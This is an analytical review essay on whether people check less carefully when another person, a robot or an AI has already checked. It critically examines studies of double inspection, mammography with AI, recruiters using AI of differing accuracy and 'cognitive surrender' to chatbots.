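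Second inspectors made significantly fewer false alarms than either other group. They may have wanted to be surer before marking anything, as Cymek describes it. They may also have stopped searching an image once they saw a correct mark on it, which would prevent false alarms without any extra care. In the last 80 images, they found about as many targets as people working alone, so their caution does not seem to have made them miss many more. However, nine targets per person is too few to rule out a modest loss.

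Most people searched faster as the experiment went on, but second inspectors kept a fairly steady pace. They uncovered slightly more of the images at the end, probably because they noticed that their partner had begun to miss targets. If so, they were still searching outside the marks closely enough to find what their partner had missed.

Cymek also asked whether people know they are easing off. First inspectors agreed more strongly than second inspectors that they had tried as hard as they would have alone (6.12 against 5.18 on a seven-point scale). Cymek takes this as a sign that second inspectors consciously chose a quicker check. The evidence for that is thin, because the difference just missed statistical significance and answers to the other questions about effort did not differ significantly.

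### Should the second checker see the first one's findings?

Cymek found that neither arrangement was clearly better. In the last 80 images, blinded pairs found 70% of the targets and nonblinded pairs found 67%. But the nonblinded second inspectors saw no marks at that point, so their conditions differed from those of blinded ones mainly in what they had come to expect of their partner. They also never saw the marks of the real first inspectors, who found fewer than half the targets. If they had, they might have worked harder, as people did with poor partners in the experiments on social compensation. The similar results are therefore weak evidence of how real pairs would do if they shared their findings.

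Cymek cites a study of breast screening in the south of the Netherlands that compared blinded and non-blinded second reading by real radiologists. Blinded reading detected marginally more cancers but led to slightly more false alarms. Non-blinded second readers may have searched less carefully because they relied on the first reader's findings, or they may have searched just as hard but been reluctant to contradict a colleague. The study did not measure effort, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

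Reluctance to contradict someone may also affect checks that two people do together. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs for 32 minutes to identify misrouted trains. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who collaborated. Collaborators may have loafed, or they may have talked each other into the same mistakes.

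In hospitals, two people often check a dose of medicine. According to Cymek's summary, interview studies suggest that double checks can reduce people's sense of responsibility and their effort, that staff neglect the procedure when short of time, and that they tend to defer to authority. Deference can make the second check fail even without loafing, as when a junior nurse recalculates a dose carefully but then accepts a senior colleague's wrong answer.

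### Position, visibility and a reliable partner

Being one of two checkers is a poor predictor of effort. In the material-testing study, both of Cymek and Manzey's experiments and both mammography experiments, first checkers knew that another person would check after them but showed no sign of easing off compared with people working alone. This was true even when nobody would see their individual findings. The samples were small, but the finding is harder to dismiss because all five results point the same way.

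Second checkers' effort varied more. They checked less after a reliable partner in the document experiment and in Cymek and Manzey's nonblinded experiment, but not after an unreliable partner or when they could not see the partner's findings. The collective effort model explains this well. Second checkers who can see that a partner's findings are accurate know that another search will rarely change the result. Blinded second checkers have to guess whether it will, and those who find the search difficult have good reason to think that their partner missed things too.

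In the mammography experiment, second inspectors did not search significantly less than people working alone, even though they saw perfect marks on the first 240 images. Cymek suspects that competing tasks explain the difference from the chemical-production experiment, where people had two other jobs and so had more to gain from skipping checks. The difficulty of the search may also have mattered. The two experiments differed in too many ways to isolate either cause, and the mammography experiment could have missed a moderate amount of loafing.

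The results on parallel monitoring are harder to explain by visibility. People in the simulated control room could not see what their crewmate had checked, yet they loafed, while Cymek and Manzey's blinded checkers did not. Workload alone cannot explain this difference, because both groups were doing three tasks at once. Cymek and colleagues point out that one diligent person can usually verify an automated system completely, so a second person has good reason to feel dispensable. The system was also highly reliable, which left even a solo monitor little to find. A direct test would keep the task and partner the same and vary only whether the two people checked at the same time or in turn.

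## Do people inspect less carefully after a robot or AI has checked?

Second checkers who can see that a human partner is very good sometimes ease off. A robot or AI that marks its findings could have the same effect, since the marks also show how good it is. In the circuit-board experiment, students who inspected boards after the robot found fewer of the defects it had missed than students who worked alone. In a mammography study, when experienced readers could see an AI's output, they caught far fewer of the cancers it had missed. But the students who came after the robot searched as much of each board as those who worked alone, and the mammogram readers' eye movements changed only slightly. So it is unclear how much of the loss came from trying less hard.

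### The circuit-board experiment

Cymek and colleagues recruited 44 students and analysed the results of 42. Everyone inspected the same 320 images of circuit boards, four at a time, in four blocks of 80. The images contained 96 defects, 24 in each block. The images were blurred, and participants sharpened them by moving a window over them with the mouse. The window was a fifth as wide as an image.

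The robot arm, called Panda, paused above each board as if to photograph it, but it did not inspect anything. The researchers had prepared the marks, and they ran a cable from Panda to the participant's computer to make its inspection more believable. In the first three blocks, the marks were perfect. In the fourth, they missed five of the 24 defects, so Panda seemed to find 94.8% of defects overall.

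Students in the other group also watched Panda work, but they believed it was inspecting different boards, and they saw no marks.

The researchers found no detectable sign that people who worked with Panda searched less of each board, spent less time on it, or eased off further as they learned how good the robot was. They had expected all three. On average, both groups uncovered between 87.5% and 92% of the board area in every block. The area the robot group uncovered shrank slightly faster, but chance could easily explain that (p = 0.180). Both groups also said they had done a very good job and had felt responsible for the task.

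The two groups differed only on the five defects that the robot, Panda, missed. People working alone found an average of 4.23 of these and missed 15%, while people who inspected after Panda found 3.30 and missed 34%.

### How strong is the result?

Cymek and colleagues report p = 0.029 for this difference, below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the figure seems to come from a one-sided test. Their test statistic, Z = −1.83, gives p = 0.034 one-sided and 0.067 two-sided. The slightly larger Z implied by their effect size would give 0.029 and 0.058. A one-sided test is reasonable because they had predicted the direction of the difference, but they do not mention using one. A t-test that allows for unequal spread, applied to their published averages and standard deviations, gives a two-sided p of about 0.03, though this test is poorly suited to scores that can only run from 0 to 5. The difference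 may well be real, but the evidence for it is borderline.

The result also rests on only five defects per person. Scores varied much more in the robot group (a standard deviation of 1.59, against 0.92 for people working alone), so an average loss of about one defect could mean that some people missed most of the five while others did as well as anyone working alone. The researchers excluded two people, one of them because they concluded that she had misunderstood the task. She had put her own mark on each defect that Panda had marked and found none of the defects it had missed. The gap would have been wider if they had kept her in.

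A more serious problem is that the researchers recruited the two groups through separate advertisements, one for a study of human–robot collaboration and one for a study of visual inspection, so that people would know in advance whether they would work with a robot. Students who sign up to work with a robot may differ from those who sign up to look at pictures. The robot group also saw marks from the first block, so the study did not measure how well they could find defects without help.

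Differences in practice may also have mattered. By the start of the fourth block, the average person working alone had found nearly 60 defects by eye, while the robot group had seen 72, each marked in red. The robot group could therefore have been worse at spotting unmarked defects even if they tried just as hard. Unmarked defects were also much rarer for them, and the radiology professor Wolfe notes in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that searchers miss more as targets become rarer.

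Cymek and colleagues call for replications with more people. A replication would need about 30 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the size they found. If the true gap is half as large, which would not be unusual for a first result that only just reached significance, it would need about 120 per group.

### Looking without processing

If the robot group did search less attentively, the effort measures could have missed it. The robot group left only about a tenth of each board blurred but overlooked a third of the five defects. Unless those defects happened to lie in the places people skipped, many of them must have been in focus at some point. (The formal tests of area and time cover only the first three blocks, but average search times were similar in the fourth as well.)

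Cymek and colleagues suggest that the circuit-board inspectors kept up the routine but took in less. They base this on an experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in which people worked with an automated assistant that sometimes made errors. Some people called up all the information they needed to detect an error but still missed it and had no idea what the information had been, which is good evidence that they had not really taken it in. Nobody tested the inspectors' memory in this way, so the explanation is plausible but untested in their case. Cymek and colleagues propose that future studies record brain activity to estimate how mentally engaged people are.

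People also look without seeing when no machine is involved. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes early work in which Kundel and Nodine tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for nodules. In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist's gaze never settled on the nodule. In another 25%, it settled there for less than 600 milliseconds, and the researchers took this to mean that the radiologist had not recognised the nodule. In the remaining 45%, it stayed longer, and they concluded that the radiologist had noticed something but misjudged it. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* reports a later experiment in which about 83% of 24 radiologists failed to notice a gorilla on a CT scan, although the gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule. If people do inspect less carefully after a robot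 has checked, they may therefore just be making a common kind of error somewhat more often.

A human partner produced no such loss in Cymek's experiment with simulated mammograms. But the human and robot partners also failed in different ways, so the comparison doesn't show that people rely more on robots than on other people. The supposed human partner stopped marking anything in the last 80 images, and second inspectors seem to have noticed. Panda kept marking most of the defects, so its few misses were much harder to detect. An experiment would have to give human and robot partners the same marks to show which people rely on more.

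### Packing gift bags

The gift-bag experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) did compare human and robot partners, though on a different kind of task. According to Cymek and colleagues, each participant packed bags for six minutes alone, while the robot worked separately, and for six minutes with a partner, either a person or the robot. Partners put their finished bags in a shared box, and the researchers told them they would be evaluated together. Onnasch and Panayotidis expected people to loaf with either partner, and more with the robot because they would feel less judged by it.

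Output did not differ. People reported less effort with the robot, but this was only a trend. The researchers thought their performance measures might have been too coarse, or that the arrangement had not felt enough like a team.

The task may also explain the result. Every gift bag a person packs adds to the total, however many the robot packs. But when a robot has already marked nearly every defect on a circuit board, the inspector has much less to contribute. The collective effort model would therefore predict less loafing when people pack gift bags than when they inspect circuit boards, so the gift-bag result is weak evidence about inspection.

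### Mammograms with a real AI

The circuit-board study used students and a staged robot, but researchers have also tracked the eyes of medical professionals using commercial AI systems. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, judged the same cases with an AI that highlighted suspicious regions. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and flagged something in 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

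The median reader caught 71% of the 14 cancers the AI missed (about ten) when reading without AI, but only 39% (five or six) with it. Readers' rate of fixations (pauses of the gaze) fell much less on these cases, from 0.47 per second without AI to 0.44 with it, a drop of about 6%. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers describing this as "reduced search effort". When the AI was right, fixations did not change.

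Taib and colleagues also found that fixations were slightly shorter with the AI, at 0.54 seconds against 0.56. They link this to healthy cases that the AI had flagged, while AuntMinnie's news report on the study, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, links it to the missed cancers.

A 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain by itself why readers missed nearly half the cancers they would otherwise have caught. Like the circuit-board inspectors, they may have looked at many of these cancers without taking them in. They may also have noticed something suspicious and dismissed it because the AI had not flagged it. That would be deference, which can happen even after a thorough search. Measuring how long each reader's gaze rested on the missed cancers would help to separate these explanations.

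The result is even harder to interpret because the round with the AI always came second. In that round, readers also cleared more of the healthy cases that the AI had flagged (39%, up from 21%). If they had simply become more reluctant to call women back for further tests, they would have both missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. That seems unlikely to explain the whole drop of 32 percentage points, but it could explain part of it. Ruling this out would have required half the readers to start with the AI.

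The year before, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, reported a more favourable result. The study tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 mammograms, half from women with cancer, with and without AI. With AI, the radiologists' gaze covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and they looked at the area of the lesion for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4. They spent about as long on each case. Their accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search.

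The two studies are compatible. If an AI draws attention towards the places it marks and away from everywhere else, readers will do better on the cancers it finds and worse on those it misses. The overall effect then depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. Taib and colleagues chose cases in which the AI missed 35% of the cancers, so their study shows how a miss can affect a reader but is weak evidence on whether readers do better or worse with AI in routine work.

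Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists dropped from 79.7% to 19.8%. The figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without any suggestions. They are strong evidence that people follow an AI's suggestions, but the study did not measure search, so it cannot show whether people looked less carefully.

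### Chest X-rays and colonoscopies

AI marks can also make people search more. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, had three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes around suspected nodules. The researchers had prepared the boxes themselves but told the radiologists that they came from an AI. When a box correctly marked a nodule, the radiologists found it sooner but spent 4.9 seconds longer on the X-ray, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. All three read with the boxes in the first session and without them in the second, so some of the extra time may have come from lack of practice. Still, AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes a similar result for CT scans of the colon, where computer marks drew readers to polyps sooner but made them take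 longer to read the scans.

The eye-movement analysis covers only nodules that had a correct box, but loafing would do the most harm on nodules without one. For the 12 X-rays that had a nodule but no box at all, the researchers do report how many each radiologist judged correctly.

| | Overall agreement with the boxes | Correct without boxes, out of 12 | Correct with boxes, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
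| Radiologist 1 | 71% | 7 | 8 |
| Radiologist 2 | 95% | 8 | 2 |
| Radiologist 3 | 77% | 5 | 7 |

The radiologist who agreed most often with the boxes did much worse when a box was missing, while the other two did slightly better. Three people and 12 X-rays are too few to show how common such reliance is, but the results suggest that large differences between people can be lost in an average, as may have happened in the circuit-board experiment.

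In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel through a camera, and an AI can draw boxes around possible polyps on the live video. For *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time* (2022), Troya, Fitting and colleagues showed 21 people with varying experience of colonoscopy 29 short recordings with and without these boxes. Their gaze travelled a median of 233 cm with the AI and 249 cm without it. In recordings without a polyp, where they could only search, the distances were 330 cm and 369 cm. Troya and colleagues treat eye travel as a measure of effort and suggest that people were waiting for a box to appear.

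This did not make them miss more polyps. They found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps with or without the AI, but the task was so easy that a loss would have been hard to detect. They were also no faster with the AI, taking about 2.9 seconds to respond to a polyp that the AI typically detected in 1.2 seconds. They mistook normal tissue for a polyp in six recordings with the AI and in four without it.

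How far the eyes move is a doubtful measure of care. *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection* (Ishibashi, Okusa and colleagues, 2025) analysed 158 colonoscopies by five experts. The experts' eyes moved less in procedures where they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, than in those where they found none (29.9 pixels every 30 milliseconds, against 33.3). Slow, short movements may indicate close inspection. The experts also looked at the bottom edge of the screen more often when they found an adenoma.

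Where doctors look seems to matter. *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, a news item from the American Gastroenterological Association, describes a randomised trial with 400 patients. Doctors found adenomas in 53.3% of patients when a system guided their gaze, and in 39.2% when it didn't. The shorter path in the 2022 study could therefore mean that viewers had stopped checking the edges of the picture, or that they were looking more closely at the parts that mattered.

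Evidence from routine procedures is less detailed. In a randomised trial in German private practices, the time doctors took to withdraw the camera did not differ significantly with and without AI, according to ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026). This gives no sign that doctors rushed because the AI was also checking, but they may still have inspected less attentively, since the circuit-board inspectors also took as long with the robot as without it. Eye tracking during live procedures would be more informative. Radboud University Medical Center has completed such a study with 52 patients, and ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Assisted Polyp Detection* describes its design.

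### What radiologists say they do

Few radiologists say they look less carefully when an AI finds nothing. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who read head scans remotely with an AI that flags bleeding in the skull. Only four (6%) agreed that they tend to scrutinise a scan less thoroughly than usual if the AI labels it negative.

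This may be accurate for that tool, because the radiologists thought poorly of it. Only 21 of the 65 agreed that it correctly identified most cases of bleeding, and only two said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Someone who expects an AI to miss things has good reason to keep looking, as second checkers did in earlier experiments when they checked after an unreliable human partner. The mammogram readers in the NHS study used a different system and may have thought better of it.

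But Del Gaizo and colleagues caution that the survey recorded what radiologists said about themselves and did not measure their behaviour. The survey was anonymous, so the radiologists had little reason to lie, but they may not have known whether they had become less careful. The students who followed the robot reported as much effort as those who worked alone, yet missed about twice as many of the five defects. A radiologist could similarly look at every part of a scan, take in less of it, and honestly report being as thorough as ever.

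## Do people work less when an AI does part of the task?

People also share work with an AI when they produce something or make a decision, such as writing an advert or choosing whom to interview. They often rely on the AI, but there is little direct evidence that they work less overall. People who made adverts with an AI agent typed less but sent it more messages. Recruiters with a good AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters without one. People who solved puzzles with a chatbot often gave its wrong answers as their own, but it is unclear how hard they had thought first.

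When an AI does part of a task, a person may put in less effort, shift effort to another part of the task, or pay less attention while appearing to work as hard. Suppose an analyst normally takes two hours to write a report, and an AI now writes the first draft. If she finishes in an hour and stops, she has put in less effort. If she uses the spare hour to check the figures, she has shifted her effort. If she spends two hours going over the draft but takes in little of it, she has put in the same visible effort with less attention, as the circuit-board inspectors may have done. She would type less in all three cases, so counting keystrokes would not distinguish them.

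### From writing to giving instructions

Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly paired 2,234 people with partners to make adverts online, 1,258 of them with an AI agent and the rest with another person. Each team had 40 minutes to produce as many adverts as it could for a think tank's annual report. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It could chat, edit the text, choose or generate images, and do everything else a human partner could except submit an advert. The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was a person or an AI until the end, but about 95% of those working with the AI guessed correctly.

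People with an AI partner made 73% fewer edits to the text than people with a human partner, but they sent 56% more messages. Their messages were more often about the task and less often friendly conversation.

The AI wrote 58% of the text on average, while human partners wrote 50%. The 50% doesn't measure how willing people are to delegate to one another, because two partners' shares always average 50%. The 58% is approximate because Ju and Aral credited the AI with any sudden addition of more than ten characters, which could include text that a person pasted in.

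This is good evidence that effort moved from writing to giving instructions, but it does not show whether people made less effort in total. Edits and messages have no common unit, and every session lasted 40 minutes however hard people worked. Nobody made adverts alone, and the people in human pairs may have been loafing themselves, so comparing the two kinds of pairs cannot show whether people work less hard with an AI than they would alone.

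People working with the AI submitted about 5.8 adverts each, 50% more than the 3.8 per person in human pairs. A human pair still submitted more in total, about 7.6. Both members of a human pair had to confirm each submission, which may have slowed them down. On a seven-point scale, raters scored the text 0.32 points higher when an AI had helped and the images 0.14 points lower. Adverts from the two kinds of team did about equally well when the researchers ran a sample on the social media platform X, where they appeared 4.9 million times.

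Some of the delegation looks like a sensible division of labour. After people praised the AI's work, its share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points within minutes, but praise had no significant effect in human pairs. People who left more of the writing to the AI also got better text.

But they submitted fewer adverts. Ju and Aral suggest that heavy delegators may have been less engaged overall, which would be closer to loafing. They may also have found the task difficult, and so worked slowly and wanted more help.

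### Does a better AI make people try less?

The better an AI is, the less a person seems to gain by working hard alongside it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua modeled this idea mathematically and tested it on professional recruiters.

In the model, a recruiter decides whether a candidate is good. She can go along with the AI or study the application, which always gives her the right answer. A right decision is worth 1 to her, and the effort of studying subtracts *C* from that, so she studies the application only if she is less than 1 − *C* sure of the answer after using the AI.

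Suppose *C* is 0.1, so she studies whenever she is less than 90% sure. With a poor AI that leaves her 80% sure about every candidate, she studies every application and gets them all right. With a better AI that leaves her 95% sure, she stops studying and gets 5% wrong. With an even better AI that leaves her 99% sure, she gets only 1% wrong. Her accuracy falls and then rises as the AI improves. Her choice to go along with the 95% AI is reasonable, because doing so is worth 0.95 to her and studying is worth only 0.9. An employer who cares only about accuracy would still prefer her to have the poor AI.

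In the experiment, 181 recruiters each evaluated 44 applications for a software job. Dell'Acqua built the applications from the records of people who had taken an international skills test, and asked the recruiters to choose on mathematical ability alone, so every decision had a right answer. Some recruiters worked without an AI, while others had one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy, and recruiters practised with it on eight applications before the 32 that counted. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

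The two measures of effort were the time spent on each application and the number of clicks, since recruiters had to click to open each section. The figures below add the estimated effect of each AI to the average for recruiters without one.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
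| Decisions that followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI, a large and statistically clear difference. But they spent only 1.4 seconds less than recruiters with no AI, which could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from about five seconds less to two seconds more. The experiment therefore shows that the weaker AI made people spend longer than they would have alone, but not that the better AI caused social loafing.

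The model does not predict this increase, because in it people with a useless AI already study every application, so a useful AI can only reduce their effort. Perhaps recruiters needed extra time to weigh their own view against advice they only half trusted. If recruiters with the better AI also spent time weighing its advice, some of their total time may not have gone to reading the applications. They opened as many sections as recruiters without an AI, but they could have skimmed them. They may therefore have paid less attention while appearing to put in the same effort, though the experiment does not demonstrate this.

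Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. This could have biased a study of inattention, but they were spread evenly across the groups, and including them gave similar results.

The effect on accuracy is less certain than the effect on time. Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters did worse with the better AI than with the weaker one, but the difference in correct decisions was one percentage point and could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.5). The difference was larger when each decision was weighted by the recruiter's confidence, but its statistical significance was still borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results for time and effort. The instructions also said that the better AI made "a few" mistakes and the weaker one "some", and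 Collins suspects that recruiters reacted more to this wording than to the percentages.

Collins also points out that recruiters who used the better AI were right 74% of the time, but would have been right 85% of the time if they had always agreed with it. Recruiters with the near-perfect AI overrode it in about 15% of their decisions, although they had been told in the instructions that it was right in more than 99% of cases. Too much trust in the AI cannot explain these losses in accuracy.

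### When the AI is sure of its answer

In Dell'Acqua's model, a person's effort on a case depends on how sure they are after seeing the AI's output. The model therefore predicts that people using the same AI will work less on cases where it is confident. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides some relevant evidence. In the study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI that estimated the probability of each disease. The software recorded how long they worked on each case and how often they clicked, and the researchers did not explicitly tell them this.

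The radiologists took about 4% longer on average with the AI, which makes a large overall drop in effort unlikely. But they may have read quickly when the AI was confident and slowly when it was unsure, so the model's prediction might still be right.

The AI made radiologists more accurate when it was confident that a disease was absent, and less accurate when it was uncertain. These effects cancelled out, so the AI did not improve their accuracy on average, although by itself it was more accurate than 78% of them.

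Reduced effort doesn't explain this pattern well. If radiologists relaxed when the AI was confident and concentrated when it was unsure, the harm should appear in the confident cases. Agarwal and colleagues think the radiologists combined the evidence badly. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, and treated its estimate as independent of what they had seen. A radiologist who notices a faint shadow and then sees the AI give a probability of 50% may count this as two warning signs, even though the AI may be responding to the same shadow.

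The researchers also offered some radiologists a bonus for accuracy, but it did not significantly change the results. If the radiologists could have made more accurate readings by trying harder, a bonus should have helped, though this one may have been too small. The study is therefore better evidence of mistaken reasoning than of loafing or inattention.

### Cognitive surrender

A language model can do even more of the work because it can supply both an answer and the reasons for it. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands one step of a problem to a tool such as a calculator but keeps reasoning about the rest.

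Participants tried to solve puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Participants could ask a chatbot for help or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

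In the first experiment, which had 359 participants, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer 79.8% of the time.

That last figure overstates the chatbot's influence. People working without it got more than half the puzzles wrong, so many who followed its bad advice would have made a mistake anyway. Access to a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. If it affected only the people who consulted it, then about 27% of consultations led to a wrong answer from someone who would otherwise have been right, which is still a large effect.

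Shaw and Nave inferred how much people thought from their behavior. Someone who copies an answer immediately will submit the same answer as someone who works through the explanation and finds it convincing, so the results could reflect either less total effort or careful reading that persuaded people. Response times would be more direct evidence of effort, although a person can spend a long time on a puzzle without thinking much.

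In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. They consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% for participants with unlimited time.

The third experiment, with 450 participants, is better evidence that people had been making less effort than they could. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while people without these incentives rejected 20.0%. But the feedback also showed them that the chatbot was unreliable, so they may have trusted it less without thinking any harder about the puzzles. Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

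Money and feedback also helped people when they had no chatbot, as each participant did for one puzzle.

| Correct answers | No money or feedback | Money and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Difference | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |

Shaw and Nave conclude that the incentives reduced cognitive surrender, and people did reject more of the bad advice. But compared with working alone, bad advice lowered people's accuracy more with incentives than without, because incentives helped them get more answers right on their own.

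### What people say about their own effort

People can misjudge their own performance. In the first puzzle experiment, people with the chatbot were more confident in their answers (77% on average) than people without it (65%), even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who said they trusted AI more also followed the chatbot's wrong answers more often. They filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so trust may have led them to rely on the chatbot, relying on it may have led them to report more trust, or both.

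The evidence on adverts, recruitment, X-rays and puzzles comes mainly from recorded behaviour. Questionnaire scores like those in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* cannot show whether people put in less effort, shifted their effort elsewhere or paid less attention.

Cognitive surrender may be an important finding for managers, as Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents it, but the puzzle-solvers and the recruiters made opposite mistakes. Most puzzle-solvers who consulted the chatbot accepted its wrong answers, while recruiters often rejected good advice, even from an AI they knew to be almost perfect. One possible reason is that the puzzle-solvers chose when to ask for help, probably when they were stuck. The recruiters received advice on every application, whether they wanted it or not, and they made these judgements for a living.

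## Does the collective effort model apply when the teammate is a machine?

Part of the collective effort model should apply unchanged to machines, because an inspector can see that her search is redundant whether a person or a machine has already checked the board. The rest depends on how people feel about a partner, and it is less obvious that people mind being judged by a robot, or feel loyalty or resentment towards one. In an exercise experiment, people tried harder with a software partner than alone, but less hard than with a partner they thought was human. Most of the other evidence concerns feelings rather than effort.

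In the earlier example, the inspector's motivation fell from 72 to 14.4 when she shared the boards and the bonus with a colleague who would catch 60% of the defects she finds. A robot that would catch the same 60% takes no share of the bonus, so her motivation beside it would be 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 × 1 × 100 = 28.8, twice as high as beside the colleague. If the robot would catch 95% of the defects she finds, her motivation would be 3.6.

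These figures leave out any value the colleague himself adds to the result, such as his good opinion of her or her wish not to let him down. If she valued that more than the half of the bonus she gives up, she would work harder beside him than beside the equally good robot.

### Is my effort still needed?

A reliable machine should make people feel dispensable, just as a reliable person would. If one good check is enough, people should work less hard beside a reliable machine than beside a poor one. The recruiters in the hiring experiment only partly fit this prediction. Those with the weakest AI took longest, but those with no AI should have taken longer still, because they should have felt most needed.

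If a team's result depends on its weakest member, a strong machine should instead make a weaker person try harder. *Cyber Buddy is Better than No Buddy* (Feltz, Forlenza and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 120 students, who held five plank positions for as long as they could. They did this alone first, then again after a ten-minute rest, either alone or with a partner on a screen. The researchers told students with a partner that the team's score would be the time of whoever stopped first, and that the partner had held the planks 40% longer than they had in the first round. The partner always outlasted the student, so the team could do better only if the student held on for longer.

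Some students watched a recording of a person they believed was a live partner in another laboratory. The others knew their partner was computer-generated. The "nearly human" partner was the same recording with a cartoon effect, and the "hardly human" partner was an animated figure with no facial expression.

| Partner in the second round | Change in total holding time | Gain over exercising alone |
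|---|---|---|
| None | −47.0 seconds | – |
| Supposedly a live person | +33.1 seconds | 80.1 seconds |
| Nearly human software | −9.8 seconds | 37.2 seconds |
| Hardly human software | −18.4 seconds | 28.6 seconds |

Students had held the planks for just under five minutes in total in the first round, so these changes are sizeable. Those with a software partner did not improve on their first round, but they declined much less than those who exercised alone. The evidence is weaker for the hardly human partner, because its effect was not significant in a second analysis that adjusted for first-round times differently (p = 0.13). Samendinger, Forlenza and colleagues also found a gain in *Introductory dialogue and the Köhler Effect in software-generated workout partners*, which used only software partners. Letting people interact with the partner during the introduction did not increase the gain.

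Psychologists call this gain the Köhler effect. Feltz and colleagues attribute it to two causes: the team depends on the weaker person, and that person performs worse than the partner. Their experiment cannot separate these causes because every student with a partner was both needed by the team and outperformed by the partner.

It also leaves open the simpler explanation that a figure still holding its plank gives people something to beat, as a target time on a stopwatch would. If a stopwatch alone could add 30 or 40 seconds, the software partners may have worked as tools rather than as teammates. A group with a target time and no partner would have tested this.

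The smaller gain with software may have come partly from lower expectations. Before the second round, students with a software partner were confident of holding the planks for about 183 seconds in total, compared with 244 seconds for those with a human partner. The collective effort model predicts less effort from people who doubt they can do well.

For inspection, the result suggests loafing rather than extra effort, because a strong partner makes the weaker checker less necessary.

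### Is anyone judging me?

Unlike a human partner, a robot cannot form an opinion of the inspector's work. But its software can log which marks she removed and how long she spent on each board, and her manager can read that log. The collective effort model therefore predicts more loafing if a machine replaces a partner whose opinion she values, and less if somebody can use the log to judge work that used to be anonymous.

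People seem to care less about impressing a machine. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) had people answer the same interviewer, described as either a human or a computer. People made more effort to engage or appease the interviewer when they thought it was human. The study shows a difference in manners, but not necessarily in how hard people would work.

Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, tested whether people behave differently when a machine watches them. In an online game, players had to stop a growing circle before it turned red. They played some rounds alone, and in others were told that "Bobby", a virtual partner shown as a smiling face, was watching. The 102 players in the analysis stopped the circle on 82.5% of trials when alone and 83.1% when Bobby watched. This suggests that being watched by software made little difference, but the game was easy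 to play well without much effort, and nobody played in front of a human observer for comparison.

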